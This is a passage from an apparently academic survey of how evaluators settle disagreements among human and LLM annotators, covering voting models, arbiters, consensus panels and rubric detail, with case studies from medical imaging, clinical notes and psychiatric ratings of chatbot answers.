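If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, each output can be given credit equal to its probability of passing, so the example output gets 0.36. A majority vote would give it 1, and a single label from Dawid-Skene would give it 0. The system's score is the average credit over all its outputs. If one more vote raises an output's probability of passing from 49% to 51%, its credit rises by only 0.02, whereas a single label would change from 0 to 1.

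Bonagiri and colleagues wanted system rankings that change little when the annotators change. To test this on real data, they repeatedly drew subsets of the annotators and measured how much each system's rank varied. In simulations with known correct labels, they measured the squared error of the systems' scores. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
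|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in rank, chatbot answers | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Variation in rank, medical summaries | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Score error × 1,000, three labels per output | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Score error × 1,000, five labels per output | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Score error × 1,000, 40% adversarial annotators | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

STABLEVAL's best result comes from MT-Bench, where 65 annotators compared answers from six chatbots and the labels for an answer were unanimous only 17% of the time. Even there, all three methods ranked the chatbots in the same order when they used all the annotators. The scores changed more, with one weak chatbot's score rising from 0.15 to 0.29.

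MT-Bench is also an awkward test of annotator disagreement. Its annotators chose between two answers, and the researchers converted each win, tie or loss into "correct", "partial" or "incorrect". An answer can beat a weak alternative and lose to a strong one, so some conflicting labels may arise because annotators compared the answer with different alternatives, even if they agreed about its quality.

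On two other datasets, one about abusive conversations and one about factual summaries, the rankings never changed under any method. Each dataset had only two systems to rank, which left little room for change. On the medical summaries, which had two annotators and 39 outputs, STABLEVAL was the least stable of the three methods.

The simulations don't clearly favour STABLEVAL either. With three labels per output, a common number in practice, it had a larger error than majority voting, although the paper describes it as consistently more accurate. Dawid-Skene had the smallest error in every setting. Stability is also a limited goal, since a method that always returned the same ranking, whatever labels the annotators gave, would be perfectly stable.

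A team with many annotators who often disagree has some reason to use STABLEVAL, especially if it wants to report which outputs remain uncertain. For a small team, the evidence supports simpler methods. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model shares Dawid-Skene's assumption of independent votes, so it does not protect against a bias that annotators share.

### When most raters make the same mistake

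In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe a case in which a vote would have confirmed errors in their benchmark, which tests whether software can detect fabricated references in scientific papers. An audit against live bibliographic databases showed that some references labelled as fabricated were real papers, and the researchers corrected those labels.

The researchers then had three language models separately judge 52 of the recovered papers, mixed with 80 fabricated references from documented incidents. The majority vote was correct for 78 of the 80 fabricated references (0.975) but only 17 of the 52 real papers (0.327). If the researchers had used this vote to check their original labels, 35 of the 52 errors would have remained.

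Over all 132 references, the majority vote of the three models was right 72.0% of the time. Individually, the models were right 87.1%, 72.7% and 57.6% of the time, so the vote did much worse than the best model alone. A majority of independent raters with those accuracies would have been right about 82% of the time, so the models' shared tendency to call real papers fake lowered the vote's accuracy by about ten points.

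These figures don't measure how often models misjudge real papers in general. The 52 papers were in the test because they were originally mislabelled, so they were probably harder to recognise than most. Kim and colleagues also counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", so an "uncertain" verdict on a real paper was scored as an error.

Adding more models did not solve the problem on the benchmark's main development set. A majority vote of 12 models caught 77.9% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 19.1% of the valid ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. The researchers had needed evidence from outside the vote to correct the 52 labels, and they got it by looking up the papers.

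## Settling disagreements through an arbiter or a discussion

Looking up the papers gave the *HALLMARK* researchers a fresh look at the evidence. Voting could not have given them that. For other evaluation labels, arbiters and discussion panels can likewise reread the source, notice what the first annotators missed and overrule all of them. They often cost more than an extra vote, so evaluators need to know how accurate an arbiter or panel must be to justify the expense.

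### How accurate an arbiter needs to be

Suppose two annotators independently label an output Pass or Fail, and each is wrong with probability e. They are both wrong with probability e², and they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). The arbiter sees only the disagreements. If the arbiter is wrong on a share a of them, then:

final error = e² + 2e(1 − e)a

When two annotators disagree over a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right. An arbiter who tossed a coin would therefore do no better than a single annotator, since the final error is below e only if a is below one half. A third annotator who votes only on disputes is an arbiter with a = e, and the formula then gives 3e² − 2e³, the error of a three-way majority vote. So an arbiter is better than a third independent vote only if a is below e.

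With e at 0.2, the annotators disagree on 32% of outputs, and the results are:

| Arbiter's error rate on disputed outputs | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 20% (same as a third vote) | 10.4% |
| 30% | 13.6% |
| 50% (same as one annotator) | 20.0% |

An expert who gets 30% of the disputes wrong thus improves on one annotator but does worse than a third ordinary annotator would.

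That comparison can be unfair to the expert, because disputed outputs tend to be the hard ones. Suppose annotators are wrong on 5% of the easy half of a dataset and 35% of the hard half, for an average of 20%. More than four fifths of their disagreements then fall in the hard half, and a third annotator would get about 30% of the disputes wrong. An expert who also got 30% of them wrong would be just as good. Before paying for an expert, evaluators should try the expert and an extra annotator on the same disputed outputs.

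Even a perfect arbiter cannot remove the e² term, because only disagreements are sent for review. The term grows quickly when annotators tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of outputs instead of 4%. The same problem can arise when one grader is a machine. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national eye-screening programme, accepted the grade without further review when the algorithm and the human grader agreed, so an error they shared would have counted as a correct answer for both.

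The remedy is to send the arbiter some agreed labels too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* adjudicated every item in its chosen subset that at least one of two LLM judges appeared to get wrong, plus a control sample that both appeared to get right. The adjudication was blind to the existing labels. In the example with e at 0.2 and independent errors, 680 of every 1,000 outputs would have agreed labels, and 40 of those labels would be wrong. An accurate arbiter who checked a random 100 of the agreed labels would find about six errors, enough to show that the problem exists.

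### Medical answers checked by doctors and fact-checkers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into short sections. Three groups, with different kinds of reviewers and working under different conditions, judged whether each section contained a factual error.

| | First-pass annotators | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
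|---|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 20 AI researchers, students in medical training and medical professionals | 21 general practitioners | 156 people who had passed a fact-checking test |
| What they read | The whole answer, then each section | One section, with the full answer on request | One section, with the full answer on request |
| Earlier reviewers' comments | None | Shown after a first judgement | Shown after a first judgement |
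| Outside research | At least one source, optional for medical professionals | Not required | A source and a quotation from it |
| Agreement between two people | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The first-pass annotators rarely reported errors. At least two of them read each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. They were unanimous on 77% of these sections, but they all reported an error in only six.

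GPT-5 then checked the sections as an LLM judge, and Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to both groups of adjudicators. The annotators had disagreed among themselves on 402 of these. Another 389 were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them. In 35 more, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had found an error, but the researchers expected one because they had instructed the chatbot to insert it. An arbiter who saw only the annotators' disagreements would have missed more than half of the 834 sections.

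The adjudicators mostly agreed with GPT-5. Medical experts found an error in about 90% of the sections it had flagged, and fact-checkers in about 87%. An individual first-pass annotator caught only 21% of the errors the experts confirmed. The medical professionals among the annotators caught 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. This ranking is uncertain because the groups read different sections. The professionals may have trusted their memory too much, since they were the only annotators who could skip looking up a source.

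These results are good evidence that first-pass annotators miss errors, but weaker evidence of how many, because the procedure pushed the experts towards finding errors. Before seeing the earlier comments, each expert judged the section with a note that some reviewers had noticed issues. The experts reported an error in 65% of these judgements, reported none in 22%, and said they would need to do research in 12%. They then read the earlier comments, and only those who had not reported an error judged again. These experts were told in the survey that the earlier reviewers had researched the section, and were asked for a new judgement "Assuming the comments are correct".

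The share of errors rose to 85%. All but two of the judgements that had needed research became errors, although the survey did not require the experts to do any. About a third of the "no error" judgements also changed. The second question asked experts to assume the comments were true, so these changes are not much evidence that they were. Experts could also go back and edit their first answers, and the dataset keeps only the edited version, so the comments may have influenced even the 65%.

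Sometimes the comment clearly helped. One chatbot answer said that Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis can both cause greasy stools. An expert saw no error until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't. The expert then admitted the mistake and did more than defer, giving a reason that the comment had only hinted at: the body absorbs fat long before it reaches the part of the gut that the disease affects.

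The adjudicators also used a broader definition of error than the annotators. The first-pass guidelines excluded checking references, while the medical experts' instructions listed incorrect or non-existent publications as minor errors. Among the sections that experts ruled erroneous, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Some of the "missed" errors were therefore ones the annotators hadn't been told to look for. But the different rules on references can't explain why experts called 35% of sections seriously wrong in their first judgement.

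### Why the adjudicators' agreement is hard to interpret

Cecil and Freedman gave some sections to two adjudicators of the same kind. Two medical experts agreed on 92 of 114 sections (81%), but chance alone would produce about 80% agreement because they answered "error" in 89% of their judgements. Their alpha was only 0.05. Two experts who each made independent errors about 11% of the time would also agree this often, but the agreement rate is little reassurance that these experts were that accurate, since it barely exceeds chance.

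Much of this difficulty comes from how the sections were selected. Nearly every section reached the adjudicators because it had already been flagged, so they saw few sections where they could agree that nothing was wrong. The first-pass annotators saw mostly clean sections. Their higher alpha doesn't show that they were more reliable than the doctors, because the two groups judged different sections. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they don't know how well adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

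The selection also affects the estimate of what annotators miss. About 900 sections passed both the annotators and GPT-5, so they count as correct even though no adjudicator saw them. Any errors in them would make the annotators' true catch rate lower than 21%. The leading question and the broader definition of error bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. Giving adjudicators a few hundred randomly chosen sections, unmarked among the others, would have helped with all of these problems.

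Experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the sections. When they disagreed, the expert was about twice as likely as the fact-checker to be the one reporting an error. In one of the opposite cases, the expert accepted a claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers, but the fact-checker found no source for it and ruled it a fabrication, as the instructions allowed. Failing to find a source is fair evidence that a journal article was invented, but much weaker evidence against a general medical statement that a doctor recognises.

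Reviewers can also give the same label while disagreeing about the facts. One answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker and the expert both ruled that the section contained a major error, but they contradicted each other on this figure, the main number in the section. According to the fact-checker's source, from a children's hospital, many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others. The expert wrote that many children need two to three times the usual intake, and objected to other parts of the section.

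Cecil and Freedman recommend treating adjudicators' judgements as another view of the data rather than as the final truth, which seems right for this dataset. Their method also found similar gaps in MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers. They sent general practitioners 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the published labels treated as correct, and the doctors found errors in 51. Some of these concerned trivial matters that MedExpert's creators may never have meant to cover, but one involved how much bleeding is normal after a test in pregnancy.

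### When neither proposed label is right

The formula for yes-or-no labels assumes that one of the two annotators is right whenever they disagree. With more options, both can be wrong in different ways. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this happened with 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about papers submitted to two AI conferences. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately labelled each claim as supported, partly supported, not supported or impossible to determine. Each model did this twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the paper itself.

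A human arbiter settled the disagreements. The arbiter saw the claim, the evidence and the two labels, and could reject both labels. The labels appeared in random order and without the models' names. Hiding the names stops an arbiter from favouring the model with the better reputation.

| Evidence | Disputed claims | GPT-5-mini right | Claude right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' discussion with reviewers | 320 | 158 | 136 | 26 |
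| The paper | 341 | 168 | 137 | 35 |

(The published counts in the second row add up to 340.) In about one in ten disputes, then, an arbiter limited to the two labels would have had to record a wrong one. The true share of disputes in which both labels were wrong may be higher, because the arbiter saw both before ruling and may have settled for the less bad one.

The arbiter had a large effect on the labels. If Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had kept GPT-5-mini's labels from the authors' discussions, 162 of the 800 final labels would have been different. They also had two people label 300 of the claims by hand, including some on which the models agreed. The benchmark's labels matched the hand-made ones on 271. Such a check can find shared errors that arbitration alone would leave in place.

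After arbitration, each claim had one label based on the authors' discussion and another based on the paper. The two labels matched on only 175 of the 800 claims, when about 163 matches would be expected by chance given how often each label appeared in each set. Both sets came from the same two models and the same kind of arbitration, but one recorded how the authors responded to a criticism and the other recorded whether the paper's text supports it. An arbiter could settle either question well and still supply the wrong label for an evaluation that depends on the other.

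By rereading the source, an arbiter can find a label that nobody proposed. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) illustrates this with language models as both annotators and adjudicator. The annotators extracted opinions from text, and the adjudicator combined their answers. On the more complex of two tasks, 33% of the adjudicator's outputs contained something no annotator had suggested, which no voting method could have produced. On the simpler task, 94% of its outputs copied an existing answer. So an arbiter's freedom to write a new label matters most when labels have many parts, though whether the new label is better depends on the arbiter.

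### Eye specialists who discussed every disagreement

Medical imaging researchers have studied adjudication for longer than researchers who evaluate language models have. Their best-known example is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Graders assign a photograph of the retina one of five levels, from no disease to the most advanced form. Early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss or mistake for dust on the lens.

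In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed on a grade. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the extra retinal training, graded the same photographs but did not join the discussion.

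After their discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate disease or worse, the level at which a patient needs a referral. Before the discussion, individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26% of these. A majority vote of the three specialists missed 25 (12%), and a majority vote of the ophthalmologists missed 34 (16%).

The discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe grade. In 80 of those 97, the majority had originally seen no disease. Since the specialists discussed only photographs on which they differed, one specialist must have seen disease in each of the 80 while the other two saw none. After discussion, the other two came to agree that disease was present, whereas a majority vote would have recorded none.

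We would expect this pattern if one person points to a small spot and the others then see it too. The ophthalmologists' errors support this explanation. Krause and colleagues had a retina specialist examine the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm. In another 20%, the graders differed over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artifact, and the ophthalmologists had usually graded too high. Anyone can check for either kind of error by looking at the photograph again.

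The discussion also changed the grading rules. The specialists found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages shows moderate or severe disease. They agreed on sharper boundaries as they went, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday practice. This makes the final grades more consistent. But some of the ophthalmologists' grades were counted as errors because they were judged against boundaries set in a discussion the ophthalmologists never heard. Evaluators who use a panel should write down such decisions and give them to everyone whose labels they will score.

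### Why a consensus cannot prove itself right

Krause and colleagues' figures compare the specialists' first grades with the consensus they later reached. That consensus is correct by definition, so every change made during the discussion counts as a corrected error. If a confident specialist had talked the other two out of 25 correct grades, the table would look the same, and those grades would be counted as the majority's mistakes.

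One specialist's first grades were closer to the final consensus than the others', with a kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.82 and 0.80. This specialist may have graded most accurately, or may have been the most persuasive and drawn the consensus towards their own view. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because either could produce these numbers.

Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked online, where the specialists took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed. The online panels' grades agreed closely with those of the in-person panel, with kappas of 0.921 to 0.963. Two of the online panels also filled in a rubric of individual features, and they needed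 fewer rounds to agree.

If the outcome depended mainly on who argued best, separate panels should have disagreed more than this. The result therefore weakens the worry about a single persuasive specialist, but doesn't remove it. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing neighbouring grades barely lowers the score. In the earlier study, the specialists' majority vote reached a kappa of 0.91 with the consensus while missing 12% of the patients who needed a referral. Two panels with a kappa of 0.92 could differ on a similar proportion.

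Several panels can also share a mistake, because retina specialists have similar training and all of these panels looked at the same photographs. Krause and colleagues, for example, also graded macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, by looking for the fatty deposits that often accompany it. Doctors generally need a stereoscopic image or a cross-sectional scan to diagnose the swelling itself, so panels could all agree about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling.

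To show that a consensus is accurate, evaluators need evidence independent of the panel's opinion. The cross-sectional scan would provide it for macular oedema. For language models, it might come from a test that runs the code, a database that lists the cited paper or a proof checker. If such evidence exists for only some outputs, evaluators can use those outputs to estimate how often the panel is right and whether discussion improved on its members' first votes. If none exists, the panel's consensus can still be a reasonable working standard, but the members' agreement with it doesn't show that it is accurate.

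### How discussion changes minds

Discussion helps when panel members know different things. Someone who spotted a microaneurysm can show it to those who missed it, and the panel can adopt the better-informed view even if only one member held it at first. But people also give way because they are outnumbered, junior or tired, and the final label is unanimous in either case.

Suppose three reviewers split two to one on 100 outputs, and the majority is right on 70. If the panel always follows the majority, discussion produces 70 correct labels, the same as a vote. If the lone reviewer wins the argument in 20 of the 30 cases where they are right and in five of the 70 where they are wrong, the panel ends with 85 correct labels. If the most senior reviewer always gets their way and is right on 60 outputs, the panel ends with 60 correct labels, which is worse than a vote. All three panels would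 report 100% consensus. Discussion between language models can also end in consensus on a wrong answer, as in the agreement traps, where two models led each other to one.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a more selective use of discussion. They distinguish items that leave each person unsure, often because context is missing, from items on which people are sure of different answers. Their method measures both kinds of uncertainty in a first round of ratings. It then adds context to the first kind of item and sends the second kind to new people, who rate and discuss the items and write guidelines.

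They tried this on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Among the most disputed tenth of items, the guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Among the tenth that individuals were most unsure about, added context reduced that uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%, possibly because people who had given middling ratings now had enough information to form firm and conflicting views.

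For evaluators, it is useful to diagnose why reviewers disagree. If two reviewers of a summary disagree because neither has the original document, discussion won't supply the missing information. Chen and Zhang cite earlier research in which deliberation failed for this reason. If both have read the document but disagree about whether a harmless omission counts as an error, they need to discuss the rule. Asking each reviewer how confident they are would often distinguish the two situations.

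These reductions in disagreement are modest, though. They also don't show whether people's ratings became more accurate, because neither toxicity nor word similarity has an answer key.

A few precautions make conformity less likely or easier to see. Reviewers can exchange written reasons before they learn who holds which view, and the most senior can speak last. After the discussion, each person can record a final label privately. If someone argued for Fail, accepted Pass in the meeting and then privately records Fail, the panel settled the disagreement without persuading them. Evaluators can also give some disputed outputs to a second panel, as the retinal researchers did.

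### Recording labels before anyone talks

Almost all of these checks require each reviewer's label from before the discussion. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without those labels. Rett syndrome is a rare disorder of brain development, and trofinetide is the first drug approved for it. The researchers used a language model to read patients' clinical notes and report side effects, especially diarrhoea. To test the model, two nurses and two neurologists from a specialist clinic labelled 183 combinations of patient and treatment period.

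The four reviewers knew the condition well, but they decided each label together, with no written guideline. Nobody recorded what each reviewer would have said alone, so Palacios and colleagues could not measure agreement, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The gap matters for explaining the model's errors. The model disagreed with the reviewers on 29 of the 183 labels. In 14 of these, the dispute was over how bad diarrhoea has to be before it counts as a side effect. The reviewers decided case by case whether the patient was tolerating it, while the model applied one fixed threshold. If all four reviewers had independently given the same label in those 14 cases, the model probably misunderstood the clinic's standard. If they had split two against two, the "error" might be a case the clinic could have labelled either way. We can't tell which from the consensus labels, and the reviewers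 can't now reconstruct what they thought before they heard each other.

The reviewers could have found this out with little extra work by labelling the cases separately before meeting, or by having two of them do so for a random sample. The clinic already graded diarrhoea on a four-level scale, so the group could also have chosen a cut-off on that scale and recorded it.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise and avoid risky actions, stored its original labels separately from reviewers' later rulings. Three people labelled each item without seeing any LLM judge's answer. They were unanimous on 165 of 243 items, split two to one on 67 and chose three different labels on 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The researchers left the original labels unchanged, so the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.742 still measures agreement between independent judgements. Readers can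 also check whether three people had agreed on a final label or a reviewer had to choose among three different answers.

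## Disagreements that adjudication cannot settle

An arbiter can choose a label for any output, even one that three people labeled three different ways. But if those people applied different standards, the ruling mainly reflects the arbiter's preferred standard. Evaluators need to know why the original labels differed to judge the value of the settled label.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have felt low for weeks, and the chatbot suggests calling a friend. One reviewer passes the answer and another fails it. There are at least four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

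| Source | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reviewer missed the last line, which gives a helpline number | Point out the line and let the reviewer correct the label |
| Missing information | Neither reviewer can see whether the user mentioned suicide earlier | Show them the whole conversation, or let them answer "cannot tell" |
| An unclear rubric | The rubric asks for a "suitable referral" but doesn't say whether a friend counts | Clarify the rule and relabel the outputs it affects |
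| Different values or professional standards | One reviewer thinks chatbots should always direct people to a professional, while the other thinks this drives them away | Decide openly whose standard applies, or keep both labels |

An arbiter is good at correcting slips but can't supply missing information. If the rubric is unclear, the arbiter can settle one case, but the next reviewer will face the same problem unless someone changes the rubric.

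Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly distinguish between failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policies and differing values. They criticise majority voting for treating all three alike, and warn that the line between ambiguity and values is often blurry. In one of their examples, a policy against "offensive language" doesn't say whether annotators should flag such language when someone quotes it for teaching. Whoever clarifies that policy has to decide how much offence is acceptable for the sake of education.

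Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels to learn which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that annotator to call a text unsafe. When they tested this method on labels from language models, it predicted more than 80% of them correctly.

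Comparing an annotator's labels across many items can help identify slips, because a slip affects a single label while a personal rule affects many. It is less useful for telling the other causes apart. An annotator who misunderstands a policy may produce exactly the same labels as one who understands it but disagrees with it, so someone still has to talk to the annotators.

### How often experts really disagree

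Many disputes turn out to be trivial. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) records why cancer specialists disagreed while producing reference answers for an AI system. The system had to answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using years of hospital records. Some questions, such as whether a patient was taking a certain drug, needed only one document. Others, such as whether a patient was eligible for a particular cell therapy, required several kinds of evidence.

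Two oncologists from a group of four separately answered each of 500 questions, without seeing any AI output. They agreed on 326. Both abstained on 29, which the researchers dropped. A senior haematologist reviewed the remaining 145, settling 143 and abstaining on two.

| Why the two answers differed | Share of the 143 settled cases |
|---|---|
| The answers were equivalent | 39.2% |
| One oncologist made an error or omission that would not affect treatment | 36.4% |
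| The disagreement was clinically significant | 8.4% |
| The question or the evidence was ambiguous | 7.0% |
| One oncologist abstained | 5.6% |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 3.5% |

Both oncologists were right in about 43% of these cases, and a stricter answer format might have avoided those disputes. Another 36% involved minor slips, which an arbiter can correct. Only 22 of the 143 cases, or about 15%, involved clinically significant disagreements or ambiguous questions.

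We can't tell from those 22 cases how often doctors hold different professional standards, because the classification had no category for that. The haematologist would probably have counted such a case as clinically significant, along with serious mistakes. The haematologist also drafted the questions, settled the disputes and classified the reasons for them. The oncologists were answering questions about medical records, and most of those questions can be answered from the file. People who rate a chatbot's tone or safety have no such file to consult, so we should expect more of their disagreements to remain after careful review.

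### What a longer rubric can settle

If annotators disagree because a rule is vague, the obvious solution is to make the rule more detailed. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, using AI to help write a long document of decision rules, exceptions and worked examples for each category of harm. The one on harassment is more than 300 lines long.

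They then had several language models label real ChatGPT conversations, using either a short paragraph or the full document. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full document, the two models disagreed in 0.4 of every 1,000. This 57-fold reduction in disagreement between models was the largest improvement in the study.

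The researchers didn't test whether the long document also helps people, because their human annotators never worked from the short one. People who used the long one still disagreed often. When three people labelled test conversations for non-violent crime, they didn't all agree on 301 of every 1,000, compared with 84 for three language models. Some annotators put a conversation in a neighbouring category and overlooked that it also belonged under non-violent crime. Others flagged anything that looked harmful on the surface without working through the decision rules. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't hold so many rules in mind. This is plausible, and it is a reason to test a long rubric on the people who will use it.

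Three leading models still disagreed 191 times when given the full documents, and not all of these disagreements came from gaps in the rules. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found that most cases were genuinely ambiguous. Each model had cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. In one common type of case, a user asked the model to play a character in a scene aimed at a real person.

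An organisation can choose a level of suspicion and write it into the rubric. That would make the labels more consistent by adopting one side's view, but anyone who already thought the policy too suspicious would still think so.

Detail can also make labels less valid. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. They focused on getting their coders to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

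Kraus and Kroll conclude that for subjective concepts, evaluators should rely more on people's ordinary understanding and expect some disagreement. Berlin and Swanda want rules that leave annotators as little to interpret as possible. The two recommendations suit different purposes. A company can define its content policy as precisely as it likes, so strict rules work for labels that record whether an output breaks that policy. But if the label is meant to record whether people find an output insulting, annotators may apply a 300-line definition instead of reporting the reactions that the evaluation was supposed to measure.

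### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether professional training gives mental health experts a shared standard that makes long rubrics unnecessary. They presented the study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, at the FAccT conference.

The researchers wrote messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. They collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Another of the eight, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", measured how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of a language model.

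The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together in a calibration session, where they went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. They then rated the responses separately, with a description of every score on the screen and without knowing which model had written each response.

They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and anything below 0.40 is poor under the researchers' guidelines. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the guidelines' 0.60 threshold for good reliability.

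An intraclass correlation can be low even when ratings are close together, if the responses differ little in quality, so the coefficients alone may exaggerate how far apart the psychiatrists were. But their ratings on boundaries were far apart. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.1, while Expert A averaged 3.8. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2, a pattern too regular to come from carelessness.

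Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists diverged most on suicide and self-harm, where agreement matters most. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, was 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. However, their detailed results show a slightly higher deviation, 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

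The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but not large. For example, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have a mean absolute deviation of 0.67, and ratings of 3, 4 and 4 have one of 0.44. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed noticeably about every kind of problem, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones.

### What the psychiatrists were looking for

Interviews after the rating suggested reasons for the pattern. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided direct harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Expert B cared more about whether the user would go on to seek help. For B, a safe but cold response could fail because the user might close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about the person it is addressing.

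C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, which explains the low scores. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, and each psychiatrist seems to have applied their own consistently.

The interviews explain other results less well. Jafari and colleagues present C as the strictest rater throughout, partly because C gave the highest scores for the severity and likelihood of harm. But they describe those two scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score for every quality, while in the results section, a higher harm score means more harm. If the methods section is right, C considered the responses the least harmful.

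### The case against forced consensus

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have solved the problem. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and a longer discussion might have led them to conform, as can happen on any panel. To agree on a score for boundaries, at least one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible professional standard. The researchers also argue that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to reveal, and that psychiatry, where Expert B said "there's no blood test for a good response," may not have one.

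They object to averaging for similar reasons. A developer who trains or tests a model on the average of A's and C's ratings adopts a compromise that nobody chose, and that compromise affects users. Frequent disclaimers may stop people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but they may also discourage people who have nowhere else to get help.

The argument is strong for boundaries, where the interviews are consistent with the ratings, but the evidence is not enough to support a general case against adjudication. The psychiatrists never met to discuss the responses they had rated differently, so nobody knows how many of these differences discussion would have resolved. They also had only ninety minutes to calibrate eight scales, whereas retina specialists refined their grading rules while arguing about particular photographs. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreements may have been mistakes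 that a colleague could have quickly pointed out.

With only three raters, the study also can't show whether one rater's scores reflect a school of thought or personal habits. Expert C may represent many culturally minded psychiatrists or may be a strict marker. All three raters trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that such disagreement can occur, and say other panels need to repeat the study before anyone draws broader conclusions.

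Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the researchers couldn't measure whether each would give the same rating again. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts rescored business proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. These percentages could be from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how common such changes are. But if the psychiatrists' ratings also varied from day to day, some of their apparent disagreement with each other came from that inconsistency.

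Part of the dispute over boundaries might also disappear if the rubric asked about facts. Reviewers could record separately whether a response reminds the user that they are talking to an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably agree on both, but they would still disagree about whether the reminder should be compulsory. That is a policy question, which a developer, health service or regulator could answer once for all 360 responses. A third psychiatrist who broke the tie on each response would only be voting on that same policy each time.

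### When several ratings are defensible

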